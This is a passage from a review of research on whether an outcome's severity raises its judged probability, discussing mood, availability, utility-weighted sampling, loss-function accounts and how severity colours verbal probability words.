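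In both experiments, people's feelings were changed by something other than the consequences of the event they were judging. Johnson and Tversky's participants were saddened by a newspaper story about a stranger, and this affected their estimates of unrelated dangers. The severity effect also requires an event's own consequences to cause the feeling that raises its judged probability. That is plausible, but experiments on mood do not test it.

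### Anxiety and depression

If negative feelings raise judged probability, people who have them often should expect more misfortune, and clinical psychologists find that they do. Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure this tendency in *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*. People rate how likely 12 bad events and 12 good ones are to happen to them, on a seven-point scale from "Would never happen to me" to "Would definitely happen to me". Their score is the rating for bad events minus the rating for good ones.

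The researchers chose the 24 events from a list of 127 after testing them on 228 students at a university in Istanbul. These students considered the selected good events a little more likely than the bad ones, with averages of about 4.7 and 4.2. In a new sample of 170 students, the score correlated 0.59 with the severity of depressive symptoms and 0.34 with anxiety. These figures are more trustworthy than those from the first sample, which would have been inflated because the researchers selected events partly for their correlation with symptoms. People's scores were very stable over about four weeks (a correlation of 0.88), so the questionnaire seems to measure a lasting outlook more than a passing mood.

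This doesn't prove that feelings distort judged probabilities. The bad events include "You will feel inferior to others" and "You will be unable to confide in anyone". A depressed student may be right to expect these, and some are close to being symptoms of depression. The causation could also run the other way, with people becoming depressed because they expect bad things. Booth and colleagues cite evidence that expectations of this kind predict later symptoms.

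The researchers used a verbal answer scale instead of a numerical one because earlier research had found that the link between symptoms and judged likelihood weakens when people give percentages, perhaps because numbers encourage more analytical thinking. If so, feelings may affect the choice of a phrase such as "would probably happen" more than an estimate of 60%, and correlations from a verbal scale may overstate how much anxiety would change a numerical forecast.

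The questionnaire does not vary severity while holding the evidence fixed, so it cannot show whether anxious people have a larger severity effect. They might give higher estimates for all unpleasant outcomes, whether the apples are poisonous or just sour. To find out, researchers could measure anxiety in people who do the orchard task and check whether the gap between estimates for the two stories is larger among more anxious people.

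### Arousal in place of dread

In Vosgerau's rival account, people mistake arousal, the tension or excitement of having a stake in an outcome, for a sign that the outcome is likely. The feeling does not have to be bad, so a football fan before a final might overestimate the chance of victory when thinking about winning and the chance of defeat when thinking about losing.

Both dread and arousal should make a terrible outcome seem likelier than a neutral one. Only arousal should do the same for a wonderful outcome. Vosgerau reported four studies in support of arousal, the last of them with football fans. The first found that arousal raised likelihood judgments, and the second that people misattributed the arousal they felt from having a stake in the outcome.

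Besides the failed replications by de Molière and Harris, four experiments in Harris's thesis are evidence against arousal misattribution, because good outcomes had no effect on estimates made from a grid. In *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, De Moliere (2015) tested whether people who sense their bodily state more accurately show a stronger effect, as they might if people read their own arousal as likelihood. Two experiments gave preliminary evidence of this when people rated their own sensitivity, but not when De Moliere measured it objectively. Measurements of sweating on the skin, a standard sign of arousal, did not support the account either. There is currently little reason to believe in arousal misattribution, but Harris and De Moliere favour a different explanation of the severity effect, so a test by researchers with no stake in the dispute would be welcome.

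The evidence supports dread better than arousal, but not strongly. A dread account predicts the absence of an effect for good outcomes. But skin measurements should also pick up fear, so if fear were raising the estimates, one might have expected the measurements to show some connection with them. Harris proposes that severity matters only when somebody can still act. If that is correct, it counts against fear as the main cause, because fear is not obviously weaker when nobody can prevent a disaster. Johnson and Tversky's experiment remains the best reason to think that bad feelings can raise a judged frequency, but neither it nor the risk ratings and payments show that dreading an outcome makes people judge that same outcome more probable.

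## The case that extreme outcomes come to mind too easily

A terrible outcome could also seem more likely because people can picture it easily, whether or not it frightens them. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. The shortcut usually works, because people remember more examples of common things than of rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Someone who has driven to work 2,000 times and crashed once will probably remember the crash better than any other drive. A gambler may remember one big win just as well, so on this account wonderful outcomes should also seem too likely.

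### Judging causes of death

The best-known evidence comes from the Oregon group that ran the dread surveys. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death. They asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and by what ratio. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes, and on average the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

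Other students estimated the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to this tendency and checked which estimates lay above or below it. Estimates for tornadoes, floods, homicide and accidents lay above the curve, and those for asthma, diabetes and strokes lay below. In one group, the typical estimate was 688 deaths a year for tornadoes and 128 for lightning. The true figures were about 90 and 107.

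Tornadoes may be more memorable because they kill several people at once, but the students had also read more about them. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and one from lightning. Across all the causes, both newspaper coverage and the number of people killed per incident helped predict which deaths the students overestimated. *How do people judge risks*, which later compared several explanations, found that people's answers were best explained by the cases they recalled among people they knew, and that the media played a negligible role. The general pattern, at least, is robust. Ipsos' *Why do you think fewer people die from disease*, a survey of 16,000 people in 32 countries, also found that people underestimated deaths from disease and overestimated deaths from violence and accidents.

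Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students that vivid and well-publicised deaths tend to seem more common than they are, but these students did no better than 22 who were not warned.

All 41 causes end in death, so the study provides little evidence about whether a worse outcome for the victim raises judged probability. It also has the usual weakness of comparisons between real events, which differ in frequency and news coverage as well as in severity.

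### Imagining an outcome

People can also find an event easier to picture because they have just imagined it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not affect their predictions of the team's record. Explaining why the imagined event might happen made no further difference, so picturing it seems to have been enough.

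Neither experiment varied severity. For imagination to produce a severity effect, people must also imagine bad outcomes more readily than mild ones. The psychologists Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich argued that they do. Many people are reluctant to swap lottery tickets, although every ticket has the same chance of winning. In *Another look at why people are reluctant to exchange lottery tickets* (2007), they found that people judged a ticket more likely to win if they had given it away, and more likely still if its winning would be more painful. They suggest that people imagine the painful result and then find it easier to believe. This comes close to a severity effect with fixed odds, since how painful a win would be doesn't affect the draw.

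The same two researchers extended the idea in *Why people are reluctant to tempt fate* (2008). Cognition and Culture's *Intuitive fatalism* describes one of the experiments, in which participants read about Jon, who was waiting to hear whether Stanford would admit him. They thought he was less likely to get in if he wore a Stanford T-shirt than if he left it in a drawer. Wearing the shirt would make a rejection more embarrassing, so it would come to mind more easily.

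Attempts to replicate this research have had mixed results. Risen and Gilovich had found a larger effect in people who were busy with another mental task, as expected if bad prospects come to mind automatically and busy people have less capacity to correct for them. Mathur, Bart-Plange and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested this with 754 people at four universities, using a procedure they had developed with Risen and Gilovich. They found neither the basic effect nor an increase when people were busy. An earlier large project had found the basic effect, but smaller than in the original study. The effect may therefore be real but small, and there is now little reason to believe the evidence that it arises automatically.

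Insurance offers another possible test, because it makes a loss less severe but no less likely. According to Scientific American's *Better Safe Than Sorry*, the psychologist Orit Tykocinski asked people to imagine a trip to Bangkok with or without insurance. Those who imagined having insurance judged illness or lost luggage less likely. Other researchers later looked for this effect and did not find it.

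### Utility-weighted sampling

Availability is a loose idea until somebody specifies how much more easily extreme outcomes come to mind. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, propose a formula. They assume that a person who is weighing a decision imagines a few possible outcomes, one at a time. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that a given outcome o is the next to come to mind is

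q(o) ∝ p(o) · |u(o)|,

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability and |u(o)| is its extremity, meaning how far its utility lies from zero in either direction. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values have to be scaled to add up to 1. They call this utility-weighted sampling.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of an outcome of size 100 and a 99% chance of an outcome of size 5. The first gets a weight of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second a weight of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. The extreme outcome therefore makes up 1/5.95, or about 17%, of what the person imagines, although its probability is 1%.

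Imagining extreme outcomes more often than they occur can be a good way to make decisions when there is little time. Lieder and colleagues consider a risk such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, with a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster of size one billion and no other outcome larger than 1. The expected loss is about 1,000, so the rider should wear the helmet. Riders who imagined outcomes in proportion to their real probability would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster. With utility-weighted sampling, which favours extreme outcomes, the disaster would almost certainly be the first thing they imagined. Favouring extreme outcomes adds some bias to an estimate made from a few imagined outcomes, but it greatly reduces the variance, which is how much the estimate changes depending on which outcomes happen to come to mind.

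The person can partly correct for the bias by giving each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|u(o)|, so that extreme outcomes count for less. But the correction is incomplete when the person imagines only a few outcomes. In the example above, someone who imagines a single outcome will imagine the extreme one 17% of the time. With nothing to weigh it against, they will then judge it certain, so estimates of its frequency will average 17%. The average falls to 4.2% with two imagined outcomes and 1.5% with four, and approaches the correct 1% with very many. So the model predicts a large severity effect in quick judgments and almost none in careful ones.

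Nobandegani, Campoli and Shultz (2018), in *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo*, point out that many other formulas would also make people overestimate extreme events more than mild ones. They show that any such formula can lead people to judge two events together more probable than one of them alone, although the combination can never be more probable. For example, multiplying probability by severity gives a weight of 0.1 to a 10% chance of an earthquake of severity 1, but 0.5 to a 1% chance of an earthquake that also bursts a dam, with a severity of 50.

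### Tests of the sampling model

Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. They analysed answers about 37 events from the 78 people who passed the attention checks. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). But the more extreme events were also rarer (a correlation of −0.67), and people overestimate the frequency of rare events even when they aren't extreme. Participants rated murder and suicide almost equally extreme, at about 93 out of 100, yet their estimates were roughly 160 times the true figure for murder and 10 times the true figure for suicide, so something besides extremity must explain most of that difference.

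An experiment by Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch avoids the problem that extreme outcomes are usually rare. Participants repeatedly chose between doors on a screen and saw how many points they won or lost. One door gave 40 points half the time and nothing otherwise, and another took away 40 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Afterwards, the 40-point gains and losses tended to come to mind first, and people judged them more frequent than the zeros, which had come up just as often. This is the best evidence that extremity itself affects memory and judged frequency. However, the participants had experienced these outcomes many times, and nobody can experience an extinction or a dam failure that often.

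The sampling model predicted these biases but often made them too large. For example, it predicted an estimate of 87.5% for the frequency of the 40-point loss, when the true frequency was 50%. A more complicated version that included a learning process came closer, but its best fit implied that participants initially expected 560 points on average, although the most they could win at a time was 40.

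Lieder and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts choices between gambles, using data from a public forecasting competition. When participants read the odds, the model's average squared error was 0.027, against 0.084 for a standard version of prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of risky choice. The two best models had errors of about 0.012. When participants learned the odds from experience, the model's error was 0.012 and the best model's was 0.006. These results are respectable, since Lieder and colleagues derived the model from general principles and did not build it for the competition. But we cannot tell from a person's choice what probability they would state, and the number of imagined outcomes that fitted best varied from one to ten between data sets. How much the model inflates a judged probability depends heavily on that number, so we cannot yet use it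 to predict how large a severity effect should be.

### Listing the routes to an outcome

A description can also bring possibilities to mind. Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people often judge an event more probable when its description lists specific ways it could happen, which is called unpacking. In the theory they set out in *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence a person can muster for it, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

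P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Suppose "the dam will fail" has a support of 2 and "the dam will hold" a support of 8, which gives a 20% chance of failure. If an engineer asks about failure "through a flood, an earthquake, erosion or any other cause", this might raise the support for failure to 3 and the judged probability to 3/11, or 27%. Listing reasons why the dam might hold might raise the support for holding from 8 to 12, which would lower the original 20% to 14%.

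Doctors show the effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a case of abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name. Their probabilities for these three and "none of the above" should have added up to 50%, but they added up to 69%.

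The list may have reminded the doctors of diagnoses they had forgotten. A second experiment suggests that mentioning a possibility can raise its judged probability even when nobody has forgotten it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live for more than ten years. Their judgments averaged 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The physicians overestimated the best outcome as well as the worst, so the effect comes from describing the possibilities separately rather than from their severity.

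Severity and detail are easy to confuse, because a writer who warns of a catastrophe usually describes several ways it could happen, while a mild problem may get one sentence. Readers might then judge the catastrophe more probable because its description is longer. But lists do not always have this effect. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of an event did not change its judged probability and that listing unusual ones lowered it. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, because people find a complicated description harder to take in and treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A catastrophe with a long list of strange causes could therefore seem less likely than one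 with no list.

### Applying the account to the orchard

In the orchard experiment, the whole grid stayed in view, so participants had no reason to search their memories for poisoned apples. Selective memory therefore can't easily explain why the deadly version raised estimates. Unpacking doesn't explain it either, because both stories described a single way for the daughter to get a bad apple.

Selective attention might explain the effect. Participants had to judge from the cells they noticed, and they may have noticed more yellow cells when yellow stood for poison. Lieder and colleagues assume that something similar happens when people read the odds of a gamble, but they do not test this.

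If attention were the cause, the gap should vary between the grids. Suppose the poison makes each yellow cell count as much as 1.3 grey ones. A grid with 50% yellow cells would then look like 56.5%, one with 5% like 6.4%, and one with 90% like 92.1%. The average gap would be about 3.3 points, as in the experiments, but most of it would come from the 50% grid. Harris and colleagues found no such pattern, but their studies were too small to rule it out. A larger experiment that recorded where people looked would be a better test.

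Good outcomes are a more serious problem for this account, whether it appeals to attention or to memory. A large prize should stand out just as a deadly apple does, but good outcomes had no effect in Harris's grid experiments. The account could still be right about tasks in which people have to imagine the possibilities themselves. In the dice scenario, for example, participants who disliked the stranger may have found it easier to picture the rolls that would give him the money.

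## The case that people guard against costly underestimates

Harris found that bad outcomes raise estimates but good ones do not, which is easier to explain if people raise their estimates as a precaution. Someone who underestimates the chance of a disaster may fail to prepare for it, while someone who overestimates it usually wastes only some effort and worry. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argued that people respond to such differences by shifting their estimates in the safer direction. This situation is called an asymmetric loss function, where "loss" means the harm from being wrong.

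Harris gives the example of someone whose colleague has gone to hospital with meningitis. If they underestimate their own chance of catching it, they may ignore the first symptoms and get treatment too late. If they overestimate it, they will worry and perhaps have an unnecessary check-up. If the colleague only has a cold, neither error matters much, so there is little reason to adjust the estimate.

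A mistaken estimate can only do harm if somebody acts on it, which is why Harris thinks that control matters. Control can include being able to prepare for an event that nobody can prevent. People can't stop the rain, but they can take an umbrella if they expect it, so an error in the forecast still leaves them worse off.

### How unequal costs change the best estimate

Suppose a participant in the orchard experiment cannot count the yellow cells but is sure that they make up between 2% and 12% of the grid. Every value in that range seems equally likely to her, and she has to give a single number. Say that each percentage point of underestimation costs a, and each point of overestimation costs b. If she raises her answer slightly, she saves a when the true share is higher than her answer and loses b when it is lower. She should keep raising it until the two balance:

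a × P(true share is above the answer) = b × P(true share is below the answer).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so at the best answer

P(true share is below the answer) = a / (a + b).

Statisticians call this answer the a/(a + b) quantile of her probability distribution. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general result that a quantile is the best single forecast when the loss is proportional to the size of the error, but at different rates for overestimates and underestimates.

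If the costs are equal, a/(a + b) is one half, and she should answer 7%, the middle of her range. If underestimates cost four times as much as overestimates, the fraction is four fifths, and she should answer 10%. If they cost nine times as much, she should answer 11%. Her answers differ even though she has seen the same grid and drawn the same conclusions from it in all three cases.

The shift also depends on how unsure she is. If she had narrowed the range to between 6% and 8%, a four-to-one ratio would raise her answer only from 7% to 7.6%. If she had counted the cells and found exactly 7%, she should answer 7% however bad an underestimate would be. Weber therefore expects outcomes to affect judged probabilities only when people are uncertain about the quantity and one kind of error is worse than the other. If overestimates are worse, the estimates should go down.

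If nobody will act on the estimate, a and b are both zero, so every answer is equally good and the formula does not pick one. The account predicts that severity has no effect in this case only if we also assume that people give their honest best guess. That assumption seems reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### Whether the farmer can still protect his daughter

The orchard and bomber stories differed in many ways besides control, so Harris ran two experiments that varied control within a single story.

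In Study 6 of the thesis, all participants read about the fatally poisonous apples and saw the grids from the first two orchard studies. One group read that the farmer had tried everything to keep his "free-spirited" daughter out of the orchard and had no feasible steps left. The other group read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of harming her. Both groups then answered the original question about a single random pick. The fence could not change the right answer, because it would only affect whether she picked an apple at all.

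Harris analysed data from 192 of the 247 participants. Those who were helping the farmer decide gave higher estimates (F(1, 190) = 6.27, p ≈ .013, partial eta squared = .03). The same calculation as for the orchard studies gives a gap of about 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.6. The gap appeared on the grids where few or half of the trees were bad, but not on the grid where more than 90% were. This pattern fits the account quite well, since a father should keep his child out of an orchard where nearly every apple is deadly, whether the exact share is 88% or 95%. The lack of a gap on that last grid could also be a ceiling effect, because estimates already above 90% have little room to rise.

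Harris then compared these groups with those in the first two orchard studies. Estimates from people who read that the farmer could do nothing did not differ significantly from the earlier estimates for sour apples. Estimates from people who were helping him were close to the earlier estimates for poisonous apples, except on the lowest grid, where they were higher. This would be expected if people in the original studies had assumed that the farmer could still act. However, the groups came from separate experiments, and each had fewer than 100 people, so Harris could easily have missed a difference of two points.

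Study 6 also lacked a group with sour apples. People might give higher estimates whenever somebody wants help with a decision, even when nothing terrible could happen. An experiment has to vary both severity and control to check this.

### Falling debris over a town

Study 7 did so with a new story and the pictures from the second bomber experiment. The Royal Air Force (RAF) needs a training site, and debris often falls from its planes. The map of the site shows land and a river. In the severe version, most of the land is a densely populated town, and the debris would kill anybody beneath it. In the mild version, the land is wasteland, and the debris would only litter it. Participants estimated the chance that any falling debris would hit land.

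In the versions with control, the RAF currently favours this site and wants the participant's estimate. In the versions without control, it is the only airspace available, so the RAF has to use it, and nobody in the story asks for an estimate. On Harris's account, only people who read the severe version with control should give higher estimates.

Harris analysed data from 205 of the 266 participants. Estimates were higher when the outcome was severe (F(1, 201) = 4.17) and when the RAF could still choose another site (F(1, 201) = 4.48), both just significant. But the account requires severity to matter more when there is control, and that interaction was not significant.

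Harris next tested the effect of severity separately with and without control. Without control, severity made no significant difference (F = 0.27). With control, the thesis reports F(1, 201) = 2.51 and p < .05, which cannot both be right. With these sample sizes, an F of 2.51 gives a p-value of about .11, and F has to reach about 3.9 to be significant.

The F value is probably the misprint. If the four groups were about equal in size, the F values for severity in the two situations must add up to the F for severity overall plus the F for the interaction. The F with control must therefore be at least 4.17 − 0.27 = 3.90. Combining this with the other results gives a value of about 5.6, which would be significant. It also lets us estimate the averages, which Harris shows only in a chart. The table gives these estimates in percentage points above the mild version without control.

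| | The site is the only one available | The RAF can choose another site |
|---|---|---|
| Debris litters wasteland | 0 | 1.0 |
| Debris kills people in a town | 0.9 | 5.0 |

This is close to the pattern Harris predicted, with one group well above the other three. The severity gap is about 4.0 points with control and 0.9 without, so control seems to add about 3.1 points. But the 95% interval for that 3.1 runs from −1.6 to 7.9, so the interaction was not significant. The gap without control is also uncertain (−2.5 to 4.2), so Study 7 does not rule out a severity effect of ordinary size when nobody can act.

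Harris also ran a test designed for predicted patterns of averages, which compared the severe group with control against the other three together, and the result was significant (F(1, 201) = 10.17, p < .01). But this test can give a significant result even if the account is wrong. Suppose severity adds about 2.5 points and a request for help adds another 2.5, with neither depending on the other. The group with both would then be about 5 points above the baseline and well above the average of the other three, and the same test would give an F of about 5.8, which is also significant. The interaction distinguishes the two possibilities. An experiment would need between 900 and 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 3.1 points, if people varied as much as they did in Study 7.

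### Why Harris rejects fear as the explanation

In Study 6, both groups considered the same child and the same deadly apples. If fear of an outcome were enough to make it seem more likely, the estimates should have been equally high in both groups. Harris adds that people usually associate fear with a lack of control, so fear should have had its largest effect when the farmer was helpless, but the opposite happened. Harris and colleagues conclude that bad outcomes do not intrinsically bias people's probability estimates.

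This is a good argument against the simplest version of the fear account, but Harris did not measure fear. A request for advice about a child's safety might make people more anxious than a description of a danger they can do nothing about, because they would feel partly responsible if the child died. People who read that no feasible steps remain might also become resigned and think less about the danger. Either way, fear could still have produced the results. Vosgerau's arousal theory could also explain them, since being asked for help gives people more of a stake in the outcome, though some of the evidence for that theory has failed to replicate.

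The first two orchard studies provide evidence against the idea that people just take more care when their answer matters. For the grid with less than 5% bad trees, people with the sour apples gave an average estimate of 13%, and people with the poisonous apples gave a higher one. More care should have brought the poisonous-apple group's estimates down towards 5%.

Surprise doesn't explain the results either. Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren found that when people can control what happens, bad outcomes surprise them more than good ones, and that the reverse is true when chance decides. If people judge surprising outcomes less probable, control should have lowered the estimates for the poisoned apples.

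### Objections to the loss account

The versions with and without control also differed in who wanted the estimate and why. In Study 6, the farmer asked only one group for help. People may give a worried father a higher number to tell him to build the fence, much as a friend might say "you'll definitely miss the train" to get someone out of the house. A study could separate the two factors by having the farmer ask for the estimate in every version and say in some that he only wants to know how lucky his daughter has been so far.

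Another problem is that no participant's estimate could harm anyone, since the farmer and his daughter are fictional. Taken literally, the account therefore predicts no severity effect in any of these experiments. It can explain the results only if people carry over a habit of caution from real life, or answer as they would if the story were true. Both are plausible, but the habit would then have to disappear in stories where nobody can act.

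The effects Harris found were small, accounting for 2% to 9% of the variation in people's average estimates. Small effects don't necessarily contradict the account, because even a very high cost of underestimation can only move an answer to the top of the range a person considers possible. A bigger problem is that Harris did not ask people how costly they thought each error would be or how unsure they were. The combined gap of 3.3 points in the three orchard studies would fit if people thought underestimating was five times as costly as overestimating and their range of uncertainty was 10 percentage points wide. It would also fit a cost ratio of two to one with a 20-point range, or a thousand to one with a range of less than 7 points. Because so many combinations fit, the size of a gap can't be used as evidence for or against the account unless cost and uncertainty are measured independently.

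Weber and Harris also disagree about good outcomes. Weber thinks that underestimating a good outcome is costly too, because optimism can help to bring it about, so very good outcomes should seem likelier. Harris defines a cost as a negative consequence and argues that a good outcome has none, since it either happens or doesn't. The four grid experiments with good outcomes fit Harris's version better, but Harris's definition is hard to accept in general. A patient who underestimates the chance that a treatment will work may turn it down and stay ill, and whether this counts as a cost or a missed benefit makes little difference to the patient. When someone has to act to get a good outcome, the account should predict a shift for that outcome too.

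### Whether raising the estimate is sensible

Harris describes these shifts as rational reactions to people's awareness that their own judgments are uncertain. Whether they are rational depends on how the estimate is then used. Suppose a town can prevent a dam failure that would cost $100 million by spending $8 million on reinforcement. An engineer thinks the chance of failure is between 2% and 12%, with every value equally likely. The average is 7%, so the expected loss without reinforcement is $7 million, and on these figures the town should not pay for the reinforcement.

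If the engineer says 10% to be on the safe side, the town will calculate an expected loss of $10 million and spend $8 million to avoid an expected loss of $7 million. The engineer and the town will both have allowed for how bad a failure would be, so its severity is counted twice. When the decision-maker weighs the costs properly, the most useful estimate is the average, however lopsided the consequences are.

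A cautious estimate can help when the person using it won't weigh the costs. Suppose the town council ignores any risk below 9%, whatever the damage would be. An engineer who thinks there is a 7% chance of a $200 million failure might do better to say 10%, because the expected loss is $14 million, well above the price of the work. But the engineer has to guess how the council will react, and if the council suspects that estimates are padded, it may start to discount them all.

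### Experiments that vary the costs of error

Several experiments have varied the consequences of error more directly, mostly with quantities other than probabilities. Harris cites a 2005 study by Michael Lawrence and Marcus O'Connor, in which people adjusted their business forecasts according to how costly different errors were. Weber describes a 1979 experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner in which participants judged a used car's true value after seeing several estimates of it. Those advising the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those advising the seller gave more weight to the high ones. A buyer loses by overestimating the car's value and a seller by underestimating it, so both groups shifted their judgments in the direction that would protect their client.

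Weber also cites perception experiments in which people adjust their responses to the penalties for different mistakes, with little apparent effort and perhaps without noticing. These experiments show that people can take penalties into account, but they are weaker evidence about probability estimates. Someone who says "yes, I heard a tone" when the penalty for missing one is high is choosing between two responses, and can reasonably say yes while thinking there was probably no tone.

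Paying people for accurate probabilities creates another difficulty, because they can use the payments to insure themselves against losses. In a 1966 experiment by Paul Slovic, participants judged which of five bags they were drawing chips from, and some of the bags would win or lose them money. When Slovic also paid them for accuracy, some deliberately raised their estimates for the bags that would lose them money, so that if they lost, they would at least be paid for predicting it. Insuring against a loss is different from guarding against the consequences of a bad estimate, but the numbers would look the same.

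Weber proposed a way to separate the effect of penalties for error from that of attention. If severe outcomes seem more likely because they attract attention, then making them stand out more in the display should raise the estimates, and changing the penalties should not. If the penalties are responsible, changing them should raise the estimates, and making the outcomes stand out more should not. Weber expected both to play some part.

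The most informative version of the orchard story would make overestimates the more harmful mistake. In every story, the apples would be fatally poisonous and the farmer would want the estimate to make a decision. In one story he could keep his daughter out with a cheap padlock, so an overestimate would cost him almost nothing. In the other, he could only move her to relatives in a city where a fatal disease is spreading, so an overestimate could also lead to her death. On the loss account, estimates should be lower in the second story than in the first, although the apples are just as deadly. If fear explains the estimates instead, there is no obvious reason to expect lower ones in the second story, since the girl is in danger wherever she goes.

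## How severity changes the meaning of probability words and warnings

Most of the experiments so far asked people for a number, but real warnings often use phrases such as "unlikely" or "a slight chance", which researchers call verbal probability expressions. The listener has to work out what probability the speaker had in mind. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that drew on 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average and "very likely" to mean 84%, with large differences between studies and between people in the same study. Because these phrases are so open to interpretation, the severity of the outcome could easily affect the probability a listener infers.

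Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that the severity of an outcome changes how people interpret probability words. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe one of the experiments. People imagined that their doctor had used the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. At first their estimates were lower for the more serious conditions, presumably because serious illnesses are usually rarer. Once they learned that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity, but fell again when the conditions became life-threatening.

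Weber and Hilton suggested that severe events draw attention to higher probabilities, which they called a "worry effect". That does not explain why the numbers fell again for the worst conditions. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor rarity could explain.

### A hurricane or a few snow flurries

Patt and Schrag were interested in climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had just published a report that used seven phrases with fixed probability ranges, whatever the event was. For example, "unlikely" meant 10% to 33% and "very unlikely" meant 1% to 10%.

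They gave 152 science students at Boston University one of four short surveys, so about 38 students answered each. Half the students played a television weather forecaster in early September who believed an event had a 10% chance of happening in Boston, and they chose one of the IPCC's seven phrases to tell the viewers. The other half played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and they chose one of the IPCC's seven probability ranges. In each half, the event was a devastating hurricane for some students and a few early snow flurries for the others.

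The forecasters tended to choose stronger phrases for the hurricane than for the flurries, while the viewers tended to choose lower probabilities for it. The viewers' most common answer was 1% to 10% for the hurricane and 10% to 33% for the flurries. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the probability of serious events and that listeners expect this and correct for it, so a 10% chance is still understood as about 10%.

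If that is right, a scale with fixed meanings would mislead readers, because they would correct for an exaggeration the IPCC had not made. Patt and Schrag give an example in which the hurricane would cause $10 million of damage and the flurries $10,000. The true chance of each is 10%, but readers take it to be 5% for the hurricane and 15% for the flurries. They would then expect total losses of $501,500 instead of the correct $1,001,000, and the error about the flurries makes almost no difference to that total.

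The experiment did not show viewers the phrases that the forecasters had chosen, though, so nobody knows whether a viewer who heard "medium likelihood" for the hurricane would have discounted it back to 10%. The two events also differ in more than severity. The surveys presented both as unusual, but students may still have thought a devastating hurricane was rarer, and people read the same phrase as a lower probability when the event is rarer. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, found that this effect was strong for "possible" and words that express higher probabilities, such as "usually".

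Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the forecasters' choice of words. Patt and Schrag mention an experiment by Paul Windschitl and Elke Weber in which people read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. They tended to call this "somewhat unlikely" if the trip was to Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if it was to Honolulu, so they used weaker words where malaria is rarer. If the forecasters thought hurricanes were rarer than flurries, they should have used weaker words for the hurricane. They used stronger ones, so severity itself seems to have affected their wording.

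### One rise in sea level, two islands

In 2011 Adam Harris and Adam Corner changed only the consequences of an event, using the phrase that Patt and Schrag's viewers had heard. People read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The rise would make an island disappear in the severe version, while high cliffs protected the island in the mild one. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports that readers took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear.

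The sea rises by the same amount in both versions, so a difference in rarity can't explain the result. Harris and Corner found in all three of their studies that people gave higher probabilities when the consequences were severe. Patt and Schrag found the opposite with their viewers. Harris and Corner's result changes the worry about climate reports, because it suggests that readers would overestimate the probability of a catastrophe that the IPCC called "unlikely", at least compared with a harmless event described the same way.

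It also makes the drop that Weber and Hilton found for life-threatening illnesses harder to interpret, because readings went up for the loss of an island, which is also a catastrophe. Illnesses differ in many ways besides severity and frequency, so something else about cancer may have lowered the readings.

### Whether "possibly" is a doctor's tact

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, proposed that listeners take a probability word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe because they suspect the speaker is being polite. "It will possibly snow tomorrow" expresses uncertainty, but a host who tells a guest "you have possibly had enough to drink" is quite sure and is trying not to embarrass him. The worse a diagnosis is, the more reason a doctor has to soften it, so a patient who hears "possibly" may conclude that the doctor is fairly certain.

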